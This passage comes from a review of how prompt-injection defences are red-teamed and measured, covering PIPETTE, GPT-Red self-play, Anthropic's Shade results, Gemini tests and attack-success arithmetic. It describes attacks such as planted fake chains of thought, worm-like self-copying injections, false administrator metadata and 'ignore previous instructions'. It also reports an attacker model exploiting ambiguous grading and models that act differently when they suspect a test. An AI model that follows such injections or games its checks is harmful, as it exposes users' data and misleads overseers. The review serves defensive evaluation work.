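| | Meta-SecAlign | 12.5% | 17.5% | 29.9% |
| | PIPETTE | 2.5% | 30.0% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Undefended | 70.0% | 97.5% | 93.8% |
| | SecOPD | 30.0% | 92.5% | 84.5% |
| | PIPETTE | 5.0% | 90.0% | 92.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Undefended | 92.5% | 85.0% | 50.5% |
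| | PIPETTE | 10.0% | 82.5% | 49.5% |

PIPETTE greatly lowered the ASR with little loss in completed tasks. The PromptGuard filter reduced ChatInject's ASR on Qwen3-4B to 0.2%, below PIPETTE's 1.4%, but the agent completed only 16.2% of users' tasks under that attack, compared with 58.1% with PIPETTE.

However, the adaptive tests were fairly weak. A 4-billion-parameter model wrote the attacks, using standard instructions with no description of how PIPETTE works. An attacker given a description of the defence might do better, as happened with MELON. For example, it might write injections that pass PIPETTE's two checks.

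### How far other studies agree

To support their case for coverage, Damianakis and Psounis report that adding trained attacks clustered on two templates to adversarial training raised the ASR on an unseen family of attacks from 25.7% to 30.7%. The figures come from a pilot experiment in the ReTA paper, so they aren't independent of PIPETTE.

They also don't quite measure the effect of adding those attacks, because He and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B before adversarial training with the same model after training on both static attacks and RL-Hammer's. The right baseline would have been an agent trained on the static attacks alone. The increase also concerns just one of five unseen families. Average ASR across the five fell from 33.3% to 19.6%, and the genetic search's fell from 57.5% to 40.0%. Training on the clustered attacks therefore helped overall but left gaps, and benign utility fell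 considerably, from 61.9% to 49.5%.

Better evidence comes from jailbreaks. *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, which breaks attacks down into basic skills, kept the number of training examples fixed in its training experiments. According to Damianakis and Psounis, resistance to unseen attacks still improved as the examples covered more skills. This rules out the number of examples as the cause, which is one of the alternative explanations that PIPETTE leaves open.

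*Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025), by a separate team based mainly at the Korean university KAIST and the Mila institute in Quebec, also kept the number fixed. The team studied prompts that draw harmful replies from a chatbot, and pushed the attacker to vary its prompts by changing the target. After each round of attacks, they trained the target to refuse the prompts collected so far, so those prompts stopped earning rewards. They then reset the attacker to its original weights and started again. The prompts stopped becoming more varied after five rounds.

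They added this procedure to GFlowNet, an existing method that trains an attacker to produce prompts in proportion to their reward instead of concentrating on the best ones. The original GFlowNet attacker still often settled on one subject, such as finding someone's home address. These prompts could look varied when compared by their embeddings, so Yun and colleagues also measured how evenly the prompts were spread over a safety classifier's categories of harm. The new procedure made the spread more even.

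To compare the collections as training material, the team fine-tuned copies of the original target on 1,024 prompts from each method, then attacked each copy with the other method's prompts. Training on the Active Attacks prompts gave much better protection. GFlowNet succeeded 0.07% of the time against the copy trained on them, while Active Attacks succeeded 31.28% of the time against the GFlowNet-trained copy. The paper reports the ratio of these two rates as an improvement of more than 400 times, but the rates come from different attackers against different models. The extra rounds added about 6% to the training time.

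The benefit carried over to the larger Llama 3.3 70B. Copies fine-tuned on prompts collected against a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model blocked 99.3% of a mix of attacks, compared with 70.5% for copies fine-tuned on GFlowNet's prompts. The advantage disappeared on Llama 3.1 8B, where copies fine-tuned on either collection blocked more than 99%.

Active Attacks supports the general claim that variety matters, though its attacks vary mostly in the subject of the request and less in technique. The setting also differs from prompt injection, because a model should refuse a harmful request, whereas an agent facing an injection has to carry on with the user's task. Yun and colleagues found little change in the retrained model's scores on six knowledge and reasoning benchmarks, but those benchmarks don't measure whether it had begun to refuse harmless questions that resemble the attacks.

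One clear advantage of retraining the target over using PIPETTE's dictionary is that nobody has to define what counts as a new technique, since familiar attacks stop working. PIPETTE-Red attacks a frozen model in a single pass, so it can't find weaknesses that appear only after defence training. He et al. left further rounds to later work, partly because a hardened agent might give the attacker too few successes to learn from.

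## An attacker trained against changing defenders: OpenAI's GPT-Red

PIPETTE-Red attacks a model that doesn't change during the run. In self-play, the attacker and the model it attacks train at the same time, so each has to adapt to the other. OpenAI used this method to train GPT-Red, an attacker model it announced in July 2026 and keeps for internal use. Wallace and colleagues started from GPT-5.5 and trained it with about as much computing power as OpenAI uses for the reinforcement learning of a production model. They describe the training as the largest published safety run of its kind.

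Training an attacker against a changing defender predates GPT-Red. Wallace and colleagues name a 2025 paper by Liu, Jiang and colleagues, *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, among the closest earlier work. There, the attacker tried to steer conversations towards help that the defender was forbidden to give. GPT-Red trained on some tasks of this kind, but most of its training involved prompt injection, with a much wider range of settings and goals.

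### How a round works

Suppose the gardening newsletter is one of the training scenarios. A round then has seven steps:

1. The training program picks an environment, made up of a conversation and some files, and a defender model to act as the email assistant.
2. It chooses where the attack may go (the body of the newsletter) and what the attack must achieve (the tulip entry). It also gives GPT-Red some background, such as the user's last message.
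3. GPT-Red tries attacks on the defender, revises them and submits one. The practice attempts don't count.
4. Programs and language models check that the attack keeps to the rules. An invalid attack earns nothing.
5. The program puts the attack into the newsletter and lets the defender continue.
6. GPT-Red earns a reward if the tulip entry appears. The defender earns one for ignoring the instruction and finishing the summary.
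7. Training adjusts both models.

A defender that abandons the summary whenever something looks suspicious can't earn the full reward, so it gains little by doing nothing.

Each environment specifies what counts as a successful attack and what GPT-Red can control, such as a banner on a web page, the body of an email, part of a file or the output of a tool. Some environments also limit the attack's length or require a particular format. OpenAI made most of the environments by converting tasks it already used to train its models in browsing, programming and office work, so it had many realistic settings without having to design each from scratch.

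For direct prompt injections, GPT-Red writes a message to try to make the defender break a higher-ranking instruction, such as never to reveal a PIN, and a program checks the reply. For jailbreaks, a judge scores how close the reply comes to the most harmful possible answer. The rules exclude attacks that already contain the forbidden content and only ask the defender to translate it, because the attacker would learn nothing new by succeeding.

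GPT-Red can also write and run code during its practice attempts. In one example, it used a single script to send five versions of an attack five times each, then compared the replies. In another, it found a secret PIN by repeatedly narrowing the range of possible numbers. Wallace and colleagues tested the value of such practice with a model with no special training as an attacker. The model succeeded more often when it could revise its attack after each reply than when it made the same number of independent attempts.

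### One defender or several

In preliminary runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, as PISmith and RL-Hammer did. Wallace and colleagues therefore added defenders, including ones that resisted different kinds of attack, so that no single trick would work on all of them.

Wallace and colleagues trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine models and replayed the attacks that had worked on each one against the other eight. The attacks didn't always work on the others, which suggests that GPT-Red had adapted to each model. But the nine models did not train during that run, so we can learn little from it about the effect of defenders that change. An attack can also fail on a second model because its wording suits the first, even if the technique is the same. They judged the variety of the final model's attacks by reading them, without a count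 of techniques like AutoPI's or a coverage score like PIPETTE's.

Smaller controlled experiments on direct injections provide evidence that training against changing defenders helps. An attacker that trained against a fixed model became good at attacking that model, but did worse on others and was more likely to repeat itself. In self-play, the attacker's success rate dipped when the defender learned to resist a strategy, then recovered when the attacker found another. Later versions of the attacker did better than earlier ones against almost every version of the defender. The defenders also became more robust than those trained against a fixed attacker, even one that could practise on them.

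### Attacks that GPT-Red found

Early in training, the attacker told its target to ignore previous instructions. Later it learned to plant text that imitates a chain of thought, the working notes that many models write before they answer. The target treats this text as its own earlier reasoning. In one simulated case, a fake search result written in this style cited a made-up policy, and the agent ran a command that sent out the user's data.

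OpenAI's researchers had not seen this type of attack before. According to MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026), a team outside the company developed a very similar attack at about the same time and used it in a winning entry to a red-teaming contest that OpenAI launched in August 2025. OpenAI says GPT-Red found its version before the other team first wrote about theirs. Whoever was first, the other team's success is independent evidence that the weakness is real and that finding it doesn't require an attacker like GPT-Red.

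*OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports a later discovery, which OpenAI disclosed in September 2026. In simulations, agents copied an injection into their own emails and files, so it could spread like a computer worm. OpenAI observed no effects outside the simulated tools. GPT-Red had found new examples of a known danger. Dziemian and colleagues cite work from 2024 that had already described worms spreading between agents.

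Some of the attacker's successes in training came from ambiguous grading rather than security failures. In one environment, the developer's instructions banned symbols and pictograms. The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and the checking program counted the Chinese characters as a violation. Wallace and colleagues report that their attacker models often exploited such ambiguities. For the later tests in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI improved the grading to remove ambiguity and make the checks harder to exploit.

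### 84% of scenarios against 13%

OpenAI made an internal copy of Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection Arena and replaced the human-written attacks with new ones written by GPT-Red. The scenarios and goals differed from those in GPT-Red's training. Wallace and colleagues report in their announcement that GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for people.

The conditions on the two sides differed in several ways, and some of them are unknown.

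| | People in the arena | GPT-Red |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the scenario | The conversation so far, the exact action required and the tools already used | Usually the goal, the user's last message and the text to be replaced |
| Feedback | The agent's reply, and a verdict on attacks they submitted | The agent's actions, and in some settings token probabilities and judges' comments |
| Attempts | About 500 per model and scenario, on average | Not stated for the 84% |
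| Time | Three weeks, spent as each participant chose | Not stated |
| Preparation | Their own experience, and anything learned from the other models | Training against a range of OpenAI models up to GPT-5.5 |
| Choice of scenarios | Free to skip difficult ones | None |
| GPT-5.1's reasoning | Switched off | Not stated |

It is also unclear what the 13% measures. Wallace and colleagues describe the comparison as one of average attack success rates (ASRs), so the 13% may be the rate at which stored human attacks worked when OpenAI re-ran them. It can't be the contest's success rate per attempt, because no model's rate was above 8.5%. It also seems too low to be the share of scenarios that anyone in the contest broke. That would be only about five scenarios for GPT-5.1, while people broke Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model per attempt, in 13 of 37. If the 13% does come from re-run attacks,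 the comparison is between individual human attacks and the result of a search by GPT-Red, and the combined success of all the participants could be much higher than 13%.

Wallace and colleagues also gave the task to GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker. It did about as well as people when it wrote one attack without access to the target, and its success rate rose considerably when it could practise on the target. Much of GPT-Red's lead over people therefore probably comes from practice and feedback. GPT-Red still did better than GPT-5.5 when both had the same number of practice calls, so self-play training also contributed.

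The results are good evidence that GPT-Red can find working attacks in scenarios it hasn't seen before, but they don't show that it would beat a group of people given the same feedback and number of attempts. Wallace and colleagues add that people may find new scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red misses, and a fixed set of scenarios can't measure that ability.

### A vending machine and ten coding tasks

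Andon Labs, a company that tests how well AI agents do real jobs, built an agent called Vendy to run a vending machine in OpenAI's office. Vendy talks to customers on the messaging service Slack, sets prices and orders stock. Wallace and colleagues gave GPT-Red three goals:

- cut the price of an expensive item to the minimum of $0.50;
- order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50;
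- cancel another customer's order.

GPT-Red had a description of the system and a close simulation of it. It tried attacks in the simulation, watched which tools the simulated agent used, and then attacked the live agent. It achieved all three goals with made-up metadata that made its message appear to come from a trusted administrator. OpenAI disclosed the weaknesses, and tests of new safeguards were under way when it announced the results.

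An outsider would rarely have such an accurate simulation. Without one, they would have to practise on the live machine, where staff might notice strange orders and failed attempts, or build a rough copy by guessing its tools and instructions. The test therefore shows that an attack developed in an accurate simulation can work on the real system, but not how often an outsider would find such an attack.

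Attackers can easily practice on some products, though. Someone who wants to attack users of a popular email assistant can open an account and send newsletters to themselves. The attack on Vendy also relied on a false claim of authority, which is a familiar technique that a person could try without a simulation. GPT-Red may have needed the simulation mainly to find the format that Vendy would treat as trusted.

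OpenAI also tested GPT-Red on its coding agent, Codex, running on GPT-5.4 mini, a small model. In each of ten tasks, the attacker had to make the agent leak data. It could switch between tasks as it chose and apply what it had learned from earlier ones. Wallace and colleagues ran GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 three times each and measured their successes against the number of tokens used. GPT-5.5 matched GPT-Red on the easier tasks but then stopped making progress, while GPT-Red went on to succeed at harder ones.

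The size of GPT-Red's advantage is uncertain because the comparison used only ten tasks and one small target model. GPT-5.5's results matter more to outsiders, who can't use GPT-Red. A general-purpose model with the right access was enough for the easier tasks, if its own safety training and the developer's monitoring didn't stop it.

### Failure rates on GPT-5.6

After GPT-Red had finished training, OpenAI used it to write injections and included them in GPT-5.6's training. GPT-5.6 did not take part in the self-play itself. In the announcement, Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models, had six times fewer failures on OpenAI's hardest direct injection benchmark than the company's best production model from four months earlier. They also report that only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections succeeded against Sol.

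The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* adds that about 3.8% of "stronger" injections still worked. This is almost certainly the system card's 3.77% figure for indirect injections on Sol, which TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) cites.

OpenAI's other tests gave a wide range of results.

| Attacks on GPT-5.6 | Type | Success rate |
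|---|---|---|
| New attacks by GPT-Red | Direct | 0.05% of queries |
| New attacks by GPT-Red in arena scenarios | Indirect | 3.77% of queries |
| Stored fake chains of thought | Direct | 4.1% of attacks |
| OpenAI's known attacks on search and function calling | Indirect | 9.0% of attacks |
| GPT-Red's strongest attacks, and tasks kept out of training | Indirect | 11% to just under 50% |
| Human attacks from the arena | Indirect | 0%, after a person corrected one verdict |

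The sixfold reduction is a ratio, and OpenAI doesn't name the benchmark or the earlier model, so it could be a fall from 24% to 4% or from 0.30% to 0.05%. The second would match GPT-Red's direct success rate of 0.05%, so both figures could come from the same test.

The gap between 0.05% and 3.77% reflects different kinds of attack. To finish the user's task, an agent usually needs some of the information in the tool output that carries an indirect injection, so it can't just ignore that output. This probably makes it harder to separate information from instructions.

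Both figures are also low because OpenAI divides the number of successes by all queries to the defender, so a search that breaks a scenario on its fiftieth query adds one success and 49 failures. The stored attacks in the other tests come mostly from earlier runs that found working attacks, so a higher share of them succeeds. For one of these tests, Wallace and colleagues ranked GPT-Red's attacks by success rate, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. MIT Technology Review separately reports that among some of the strongest attacks, more than 90% worked on GPT-5 and fewer than 23% worked on GPT-5.6.

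For the same reason, the 84% for GPT-5.1 and the 3.77% for Sol don't show a fall of 80 percentage points. The announcement presents the first as a share of scenarios, while the second is a share of queries. If each attempt had an independent 3.77% chance of success, an attacker would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 18 attempts. At 0.05%, reaching the same 50% chance would take nearly 1,400 attempts. In practice, successes probably cluster in the more vulnerable scenarios, so an attacker would succeed quickly in some scenarios and need many more attempts in others.

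The two cheaper GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna, had slightly lower indirect rates than Sol, at 3.32% and 2.94% respectively. OpenAI tested the models without the additional safeguards that protect its products, so the products' rates could be lower. Wallace and colleagues also report that the training didn't reduce the models' general abilities or make them refuse legitimate requests more often.

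GPT-Red's contribution to the improvement is harder to determine. Several earlier production models had trained on attacks from its precursors, and GPT-5.6 differs from them in many other ways. Wallace and colleagues don't report results for a GPT-5.6 trained without GPT-Red's attacks. The controlled self-play experiments make a benefit plausible, but they used a smaller defender and measured only direct injections.

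### Outside evidence

OpenAI built the attacker, trained the target and graded the results. GPT-Red supplied the training attacks and test attacks, so a technique it never uses would be missing from both. The human attacks from the arena are a partial check, since other people wrote them for a contest OpenAI didn't run. But they were fixed texts from late 2025 and weren't adapted to GPT-5.6.

TechRepublic concludes that independent testing is still needed to show how well the results carry over to other applications. Jessica Ji, who studies AI security at Georgetown University, told MIT Technology Review that OpenAI's results looked very promising, but she had not tested the system herself.

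Schneier on Security reported another test, in which injections against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 20.0% of the time within 15 attempts. If the attempts were independent, a success rate of about 1.5% per attempt would produce that result. The result is therefore compatible with OpenAI's figure for indirect injections, but it also shows that the 0.05% figure is a poor guide to the risk for an agent that reads untrusted material.

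### What people still do

People at OpenAI decide which scenarios GPT-Red trains on, which text it may change and what counts as a valid failure. If that definition is poorly specified, the attacker can be rewarded for finding a flaw in the test, as the reply in Chinese shows. People also check doubtful verdicts, such as the one apparent success among the human attacks replayed on GPT-5.6.

GPT-Red has had less training on multi-turn conversations, images and jailbreaks. According to MIT Technology Review, it is weak at attacks that need a back-and-forth conversation, though human attackers would find these attacks easy. A developer that relied on GPT-Red alone would therefore test poorly for a common human approach.

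OpenAI still uses human red-teamers, who find attacks that GPT-Red misses. It also gives GPT-Red attacks that people have invented and asks it to find all the variations. The human attack serves as a seed, as in GPTFuzzer, but GPT-Red can test each variation on the target and revise it. Wallace and colleagues found that examples and general advice from people easily steer GPT-Red's choice of strategy. They don't report how many of the resulting attacks work, or how much they differ from the human originals.

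## Adaptive attackers in developers' release tests: Anthropic and Google

Anthropic and Google also test their models against adaptive attackers before release. Anthropic uses a commercial tool called Shade alongside other attackers, and Google has its own red-teaming system. Both companies report the results in documents published with a new model, which Anthropic calls system cards. In the card for Claude Opus 5.5, quoted by Damianakis and Psounis, Anthropic explains why it doesn't rely on stored attacks: "Fixed datasets of known attacks can provide a false sense of security".

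### From contest entries to a commercial attacker

Shade comes from Gray Swan, whose public contests give the company a large stock of human-devised attacks that worked on real models. In the talk *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Andy Zou, a co-founder, showed a map of successful attacks on agents. Researchers could zoom in on its clusters, which he called "sub-galaxies", to analyse the strategies that people had used. He said that no static benchmark contained this data and that it was very valuable for building realistic adaptive attacks.

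Anthropic's cards describe Shade as combining automated search, training and human insight. In Anthropic's tests, it can make up to 200 attempts at a scenario and refine its approach as it goes. Such a tool could use a contest attack as a seed to alter, as training material, or as a description of a tactic for a model to apply. The choice would affect coverage, since a tool that used contest attacks only as seeds would probably stay close to what the contestants had tried, as AutoPI did when it reworked a strong seed.

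Gray Swan sells Shade to the developers whose models it attacks, so it has a commercial interest both in finding weaknesses, which show that customers need the tool, and in keeping those customers happy. There is no sign that either interest has distorted the results. A more practical concern is that Gray Swan runs the contests, makes Shade and maintains an outside benchmark that Anthropic also cites. The three checks are therefore not independent, and a technique that contestants rarely tried could be missing from all of them.

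### Success rates in coding, computer use and browsing

Anthropic's results differ greatly between settings. The table gives figures from several 2026 cards, as trade press and software companies reported them. WorkOS's *AI agent governance* (2026) and SuperAlign reported the figures for Opus 4.6, and VentureBeat reported those for Opus 4.8. Digital Applied (2026) reported the figure for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which share an underlying model, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported the figure for Opus 5. "Safeguards" are protections that Anthropic adds around the model in its products, such as classifiers that look for injections.

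| Claude model | Setting | Attempts and safeguards | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 attempts, with or without safeguards | 0% |
| Opus 4.6 | Computer use | One attempt, no safeguards | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | Computer use | 200 attempts, no safeguards | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | Computer use | 200 attempts, with safeguards | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | Coding | One attempt, no safeguards | 7.03% |
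| Opus 4.8 | Coding | One attempt, with safeguards | 2.09% |
| Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Coding | Probably one attempt, with safeguards | 0.41% |
| Opus 4.8 | Browsing | Attempts unclear, no safeguards | 31% |
| Opus 5 | Browsing | Attempts and safeguards unclear | 0% |

The 0.41% that Digital Applied reports is probably the success rate for single attempts with safeguards on, not the share of scenarios that Shade broke using its full budget. Digital Applied lists the figure next to a budget of 200 attempts per scenario, but compares it with 2.09% for Opus 4.8, and VentureBeat's account makes clear that the 2.09% is a single-attempt rate with safeguards on.

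The computer-use figures for Opus 4.6 show how much persistence helps an attacker, but also its limits. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, an attacker would break 78.6% of scenarios within about eight attempts. Shade needed up to 200 attempts to reach that rate, and even then failed to break about a fifth of the scenarios. Some scenarios must therefore have been much easier to break than others.

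These percentages may rest on very few scenarios. Both 78.6% and 57.1% could come from as few as 14 scenarios, with Shade succeeding in 11 without safeguards and eight with them. In that case, the safeguards' apparent benefit at 200 attempts would come from three scenarios. Anthropic has also released several stronger models since Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, so its 78.6% is a poor estimate of how vulnerable computer-use agents are now.

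The coding and computer-use tests of Opus 4.6 differed in their scenarios as well as in the actions available to the model, and an attack that suits a terminal may not suit a graphical interface. WorkOS therefore goes too far in concluding from the results that injection risk depends on the setting and not on the model because "only the available actions changed". The coding results from later cards don't fit that conclusion either. Shade never succeeded against Opus 4.6 in coding, even with 200 attempts, yet it succeeded on 7.03% of single attempts against the newer Opus 4.8. Either the newer model was much easier to attack or the test had become harder between the two cards. A gradually improving attacker would produce this pattern even if the models were getting safer.

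Anthropic had professional red-teamers attack Opus 4.8 in 129 web environments that it had kept out of the model's training. VentureBeat's headline gives a success rate of 31% before safeguards. The Decoder reports 0% for Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios. A rate of zero means the same thing whether the tester counts attempts or scenarios, but safeguards might account for part of the fall. If the 129 scenarios were a random sample of browsing tasks, a result of zero would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. That limit applies only to attackers no better than the ones in the test.

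Anthropic has also used its own automated attacker to test its browser extension. A company post on prompt injection defences describes it as a "Best-of-N" attacker that tries and combines many techniques already known to work. Anthropic ran it against four models, testing each with no safeguards, with an older set and with an improved set. Using the same attacker throughout helps show how the safeguards differ. However, because this attacker starts from known techniques, it has the same limits as a tactic library.

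More recent results suggest further improvement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, released in September, reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test in the card. Anthropic also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions, so good injection scores don't mean the model became more resistant to every kind of misuse.

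### Grading errors in the Agent Red Teaming benchmark

Anthropic also reports results on Agent Red Teaming (ART), a benchmark of 19 scenarios that Gray Swan maintains with the UK AI Security Institute. During tests of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from earlier in 2026, Gray Swan and Anthropic found and corrected problems with how the benchmark graded attacks. The published figures for Mythos Preview use the corrected grading.

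According to *Prompt Injection Robustness*, an unofficial summary of the card, attacks on Mythos Preview with reasoning on succeeded 0.6% of the time with one attempt and 4.8% with 100. The chart covered 14 models, and the rate for Gemini models reached 75.6% with 100 attempts. Elsewhere, the summary gives 0.1% for Mythos Preview with one attempt, which could reflect a different setting or a copying error. The two figures differ by only five attempts in 1,000, but one is six times the other. When successes are this rare, misjudging a few attempts can change which model looks safest.

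The correction also complicates comparisons with older cards. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives that model's attack success rate on a Gray Swan benchmark as 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. Much of the drop from 63% to Mythos Preview's 4.8% a few months later may be real, since the gap is very large and both results come from the same testing company. To judge how much, a reader would need to know whether the scenarios and attacks were the same, and how much the new grading would have changed the older score.

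An attack wrongly graded as a success makes the model look vulnerable, so its developer is likely to read the transcript and object. Nobody at the company has the same incentive to look for attacks wrongly graded as failures, because those errors make the model look safer. A fair regrading would sample both attacks graded as successes and attacks graded as failures.

Later Claude models have also done well on Gray Swan's tests. In the card for Mythos 5, Anthropic reports the lowest attack success rate yet on one of Gray Swan's injection benchmarks. The Decoder gives an attack success rate of 5.5% within 15 attempts for Opus 4.8, compared with the 2.0% already mentioned for Opus 5.

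### Instructions in text that a user pastes

Suppose the office worker pastes the gardening newsletter into the chat window and asks for a summary, instead of letting the assistant fetch it from the inbox. The sentence about tulip bulbs now reaches the model as part of the user's message rather than in a tool result. According to Damianakis and Psounis, Anthropic found during the development of Opus 5.5 that training the model to recognise injections in tool results made early snapshots (versions saved partway through training) more likely to follow instructions planted in text that a user pastes.

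One explanation is that the model had learned to judge instructions by where they appeared. If every hostile instruction in the training examples was in a tool result, the model could succeed by distrusting tool results and trusting everything in the user's message. A test with injections only in tool results would have shown an improvement.

Damianakis and Psounis cite this finding to support wider coverage, but their own measure would probably miss the problem because PIAtlas does not account for where the text arrives. An attacker could cover all 34 techniques using tool results alone. A system such as ASPIRE, which counts where the text is planted separately, is better suited to finding the problem. Testers therefore need to vary both the route and the technique of an injection.

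Pasted text is also a harder problem than tool results, because users often want the model to follow instructions they paste, such as a colleague's formatting rules for a document. An agent that ignored all pasted instructions would fail at such tasks, so the defence has to depend on what the user asked for. A test of the defence should include both legitimate and hostile pasted instructions, and count how often the agent ignores the legitimate ones and follows the hostile ones.

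### Google's reward for new techniques

By 2025, Google DeepMind was continuously running a set of automated adaptive attacks against past, current and upcoming versions of Gemini and using the results to train the models. Damianakis and Psounis report that Google trains on a broad variety of attacks because a model trained on hand-written ones may not resist attacks that weren't in its training data.

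For Gemini 4 Argon, Google changed how it rewards its red-teaming system. According to Damianakis and Psounis's account of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), the system is rewarded for finding fundamentally different ways to manipulate the model, but not for new wordings. This is meant to prevent mode collapse.

PIPETTE-Red has the same aim, and its designers published the dictionary method for deciding whether a technique is new. Damianakis and Psounis point out that Google has published neither a list of strategies nor coverage figures. That matters because an attacker can exploit a reward for variety, as RL-Hammer did. Google may well have prevented this, but outsiders can't tell whether its system found many techniques or one that the reward program counted as many.

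Damianakis and Psounis also relay Google's results for Gemini 3.8 Flash, a model from its faster and cheaper line. The model withstood 150 attempts by a general adaptive attacker in 60% of tool-use scenarios. When Google restricted the attacker to turn injection, in which planted text imitates turns of the conversation, the model withstood it in only 36% of the same scenarios.

The general attacker broke 40% of the scenarios and the restricted one broke 64%. So in at least 24% of the scenarios, the restricted attacker succeeded where the general one failed, although the general one could also use turn injection. At most 36% of the scenarios withstood both attackers, so reporting only the 60% that withstood the general attacker would have made the model look much safer than it was.

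The limit on attempts could explain why an attacker with fewer options succeeded more often. An attacker who spread 150 attempts evenly over PIAtlas's 34 techniques would try each one four or five times, while an attacker with one technique can use all 150 to refine it. Google may also have chosen turn injection because it already knew the model was weak there. A tester who picked a technique at random would probably gain less from focusing on it. The result supports running a separate search on each promising technique alongside a general search, as long as the tester reports the total number of attempts.

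Google's results for Gemini 4 Argon itself are harder to interpret, because the reported failure rate could mean very different levels of risk. Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Argon* reports that the model followed hidden instructions in 0.7% of cases in Google's tests. Blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's review, also called *Gemini 4 Argon*, quotes Google's summary that the model resisted attacks "in most test scenarios". If 0.7% is the share of scenarios that an attacker broke, the model held in more than 99% of them. If it is the success rate per attempt and the attempts were independent, an attacker with 150 attempts per scenario would break about 65% of scenarios.

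Mowshowitz considers Argon's resistance to injection world class, but he often had no way to tell what the scores in the 217-page report meant. He also objects that Google compared Argon with Gemini 3.8 Flash on some measures and Gemini 3.1 Pro on others, so that Argon always came out ahead. His clearest example concerns flattery of users, not injection, but Google's claim that Argon did significantly better than 3.8 Flash on every test is less impressive given that a general attacker could succeed against 3.8 Flash in 40% of scenarios.

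### Judging results without the attacks

Readers can learn most from comparisons within a single test. If Anthropic runs the same attacker on the same scenarios with safeguards on and off, the difference is evidence about the safeguards, even if the attacker has weaknesses. Two models in the same test can also be compared, although an attacker developed against one may be less effective against the other. Results from different developers can't be compared this way. Google's 0.7%, the 0.41% for Mythos 5 in coding and OpenAI's 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol come from different attackers and scenarios, and may be in different units.

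A high success rate is also easier to interpret than a low one. If the judge was right, each success proves that a weakness existed. A failure could mean that the model resisted or that the attacker was weak, and outsiders need to see the attacks to tell which. Keeping test environments out of training, as Anthropic did for browsing, doesn't fully solve this, because the model may have trained on the same techniques in other environments. The test would then be poor evidence of how the model handles unfamiliar techniques.

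Developers also differ in how much they disclose. VentureBeat compared three developers around the time of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. It found that Anthropic published success rates for different numbers of attempts, from 1 to 200, and results with safeguards on and off, while the other two published neither. VentureBeat contrasts these disclosures with an outside test of GPT-5.2 by Promptfoo, in which the jailbreak success rate rose from 4.3% to 78.5% when the attacker could hold a conversation. Anthropic's fuller disclosure makes its models look worse in places, because it gives critics more to quote, such as the 78.6% for computer use, than single-attempt rates alone would.

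Another difficulty is that recent models increasingly suspect they are being tested. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, voiced this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Mowshowitz describes a similar increase in Gemini 4 Argon, with mixed evidence about its effect. A model might ignore an injection partly because the test website looks artificial, then follow the same instruction on a real website. Outsiders could look for signs of this if they had the test scenarios and transcripts.

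Developers have understandable reasons to keep the attacks private. Working attacks would help criminals, and competitors could copy Shade, which is a product. Published attacks also become less useful as a test once developers train on them, and Damianakis and Psounis cite Google's report on how quickly static benchmarks saturate. Mowshowitz attributes the vagueness of Google's description of its safeguards to trade secrets, but this is his explanation, not the company's. These reasons don't rule out publication in every case, since Damianakis and Psounis released both AutoPI's code and the attacks it generated.

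Developers could also disclose more without releasing any attack text. Damianakis and Psounis recommend that evaluations report which classes of technique the attacker tried and the success rate for each. Google's figures for turn injection, for example, reveal a weakness in Gemini 3.8 Flash without giving anyone a working injection. Developers could safely publish the number of scenarios, the limit on attempts and the rules for judging success too, which would settle most of the uncertainties in the table of Claude results.

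## Counting attempts, checking judges and comparing success rates

An attack success rate (ASR) depends not only on the target but also on how testers count attempts, how often the judge is wrong and how much luck affects a single run. Testers can measure the last three, and fairly simple arithmetic often shows how much they change a result.

### From one attempt to many

If every attempt on one scenario has the same probability p of succeeding, whatever happened before, k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. At least one therefore succeeds with probability

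ASR@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.2 and ten attempts, this gives about 89%.

The formula applies to a single scenario and gives misleading results if a tester uses the average p of a whole test. Suppose p is 0.2 in half the scenarios and 0 in the other half, so the average is 0.1.

| Attempts per scenario | Scenarios broken | Prediction from the average p |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 45% | 65% |
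| 100 | 50% | nearly 100% |

Extra attempts add little in scenarios that are already easy to break and nothing in the others. Whenever p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, varies between scenarios, as it did in Shade's computer-use tests, using the average p overestimates how many scenarios will be broken when each gets more than one attempt.

A better prediction has to take the variation into account. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, describe how p varies across harmful requests with a Beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. For a large number of attempts N, the success rate is then approximately

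ASR@N ≈ 1 − c N^(−α)

where c depends on α and β. A small α means that many requests have a p close to zero, so the success rate rises slowly.

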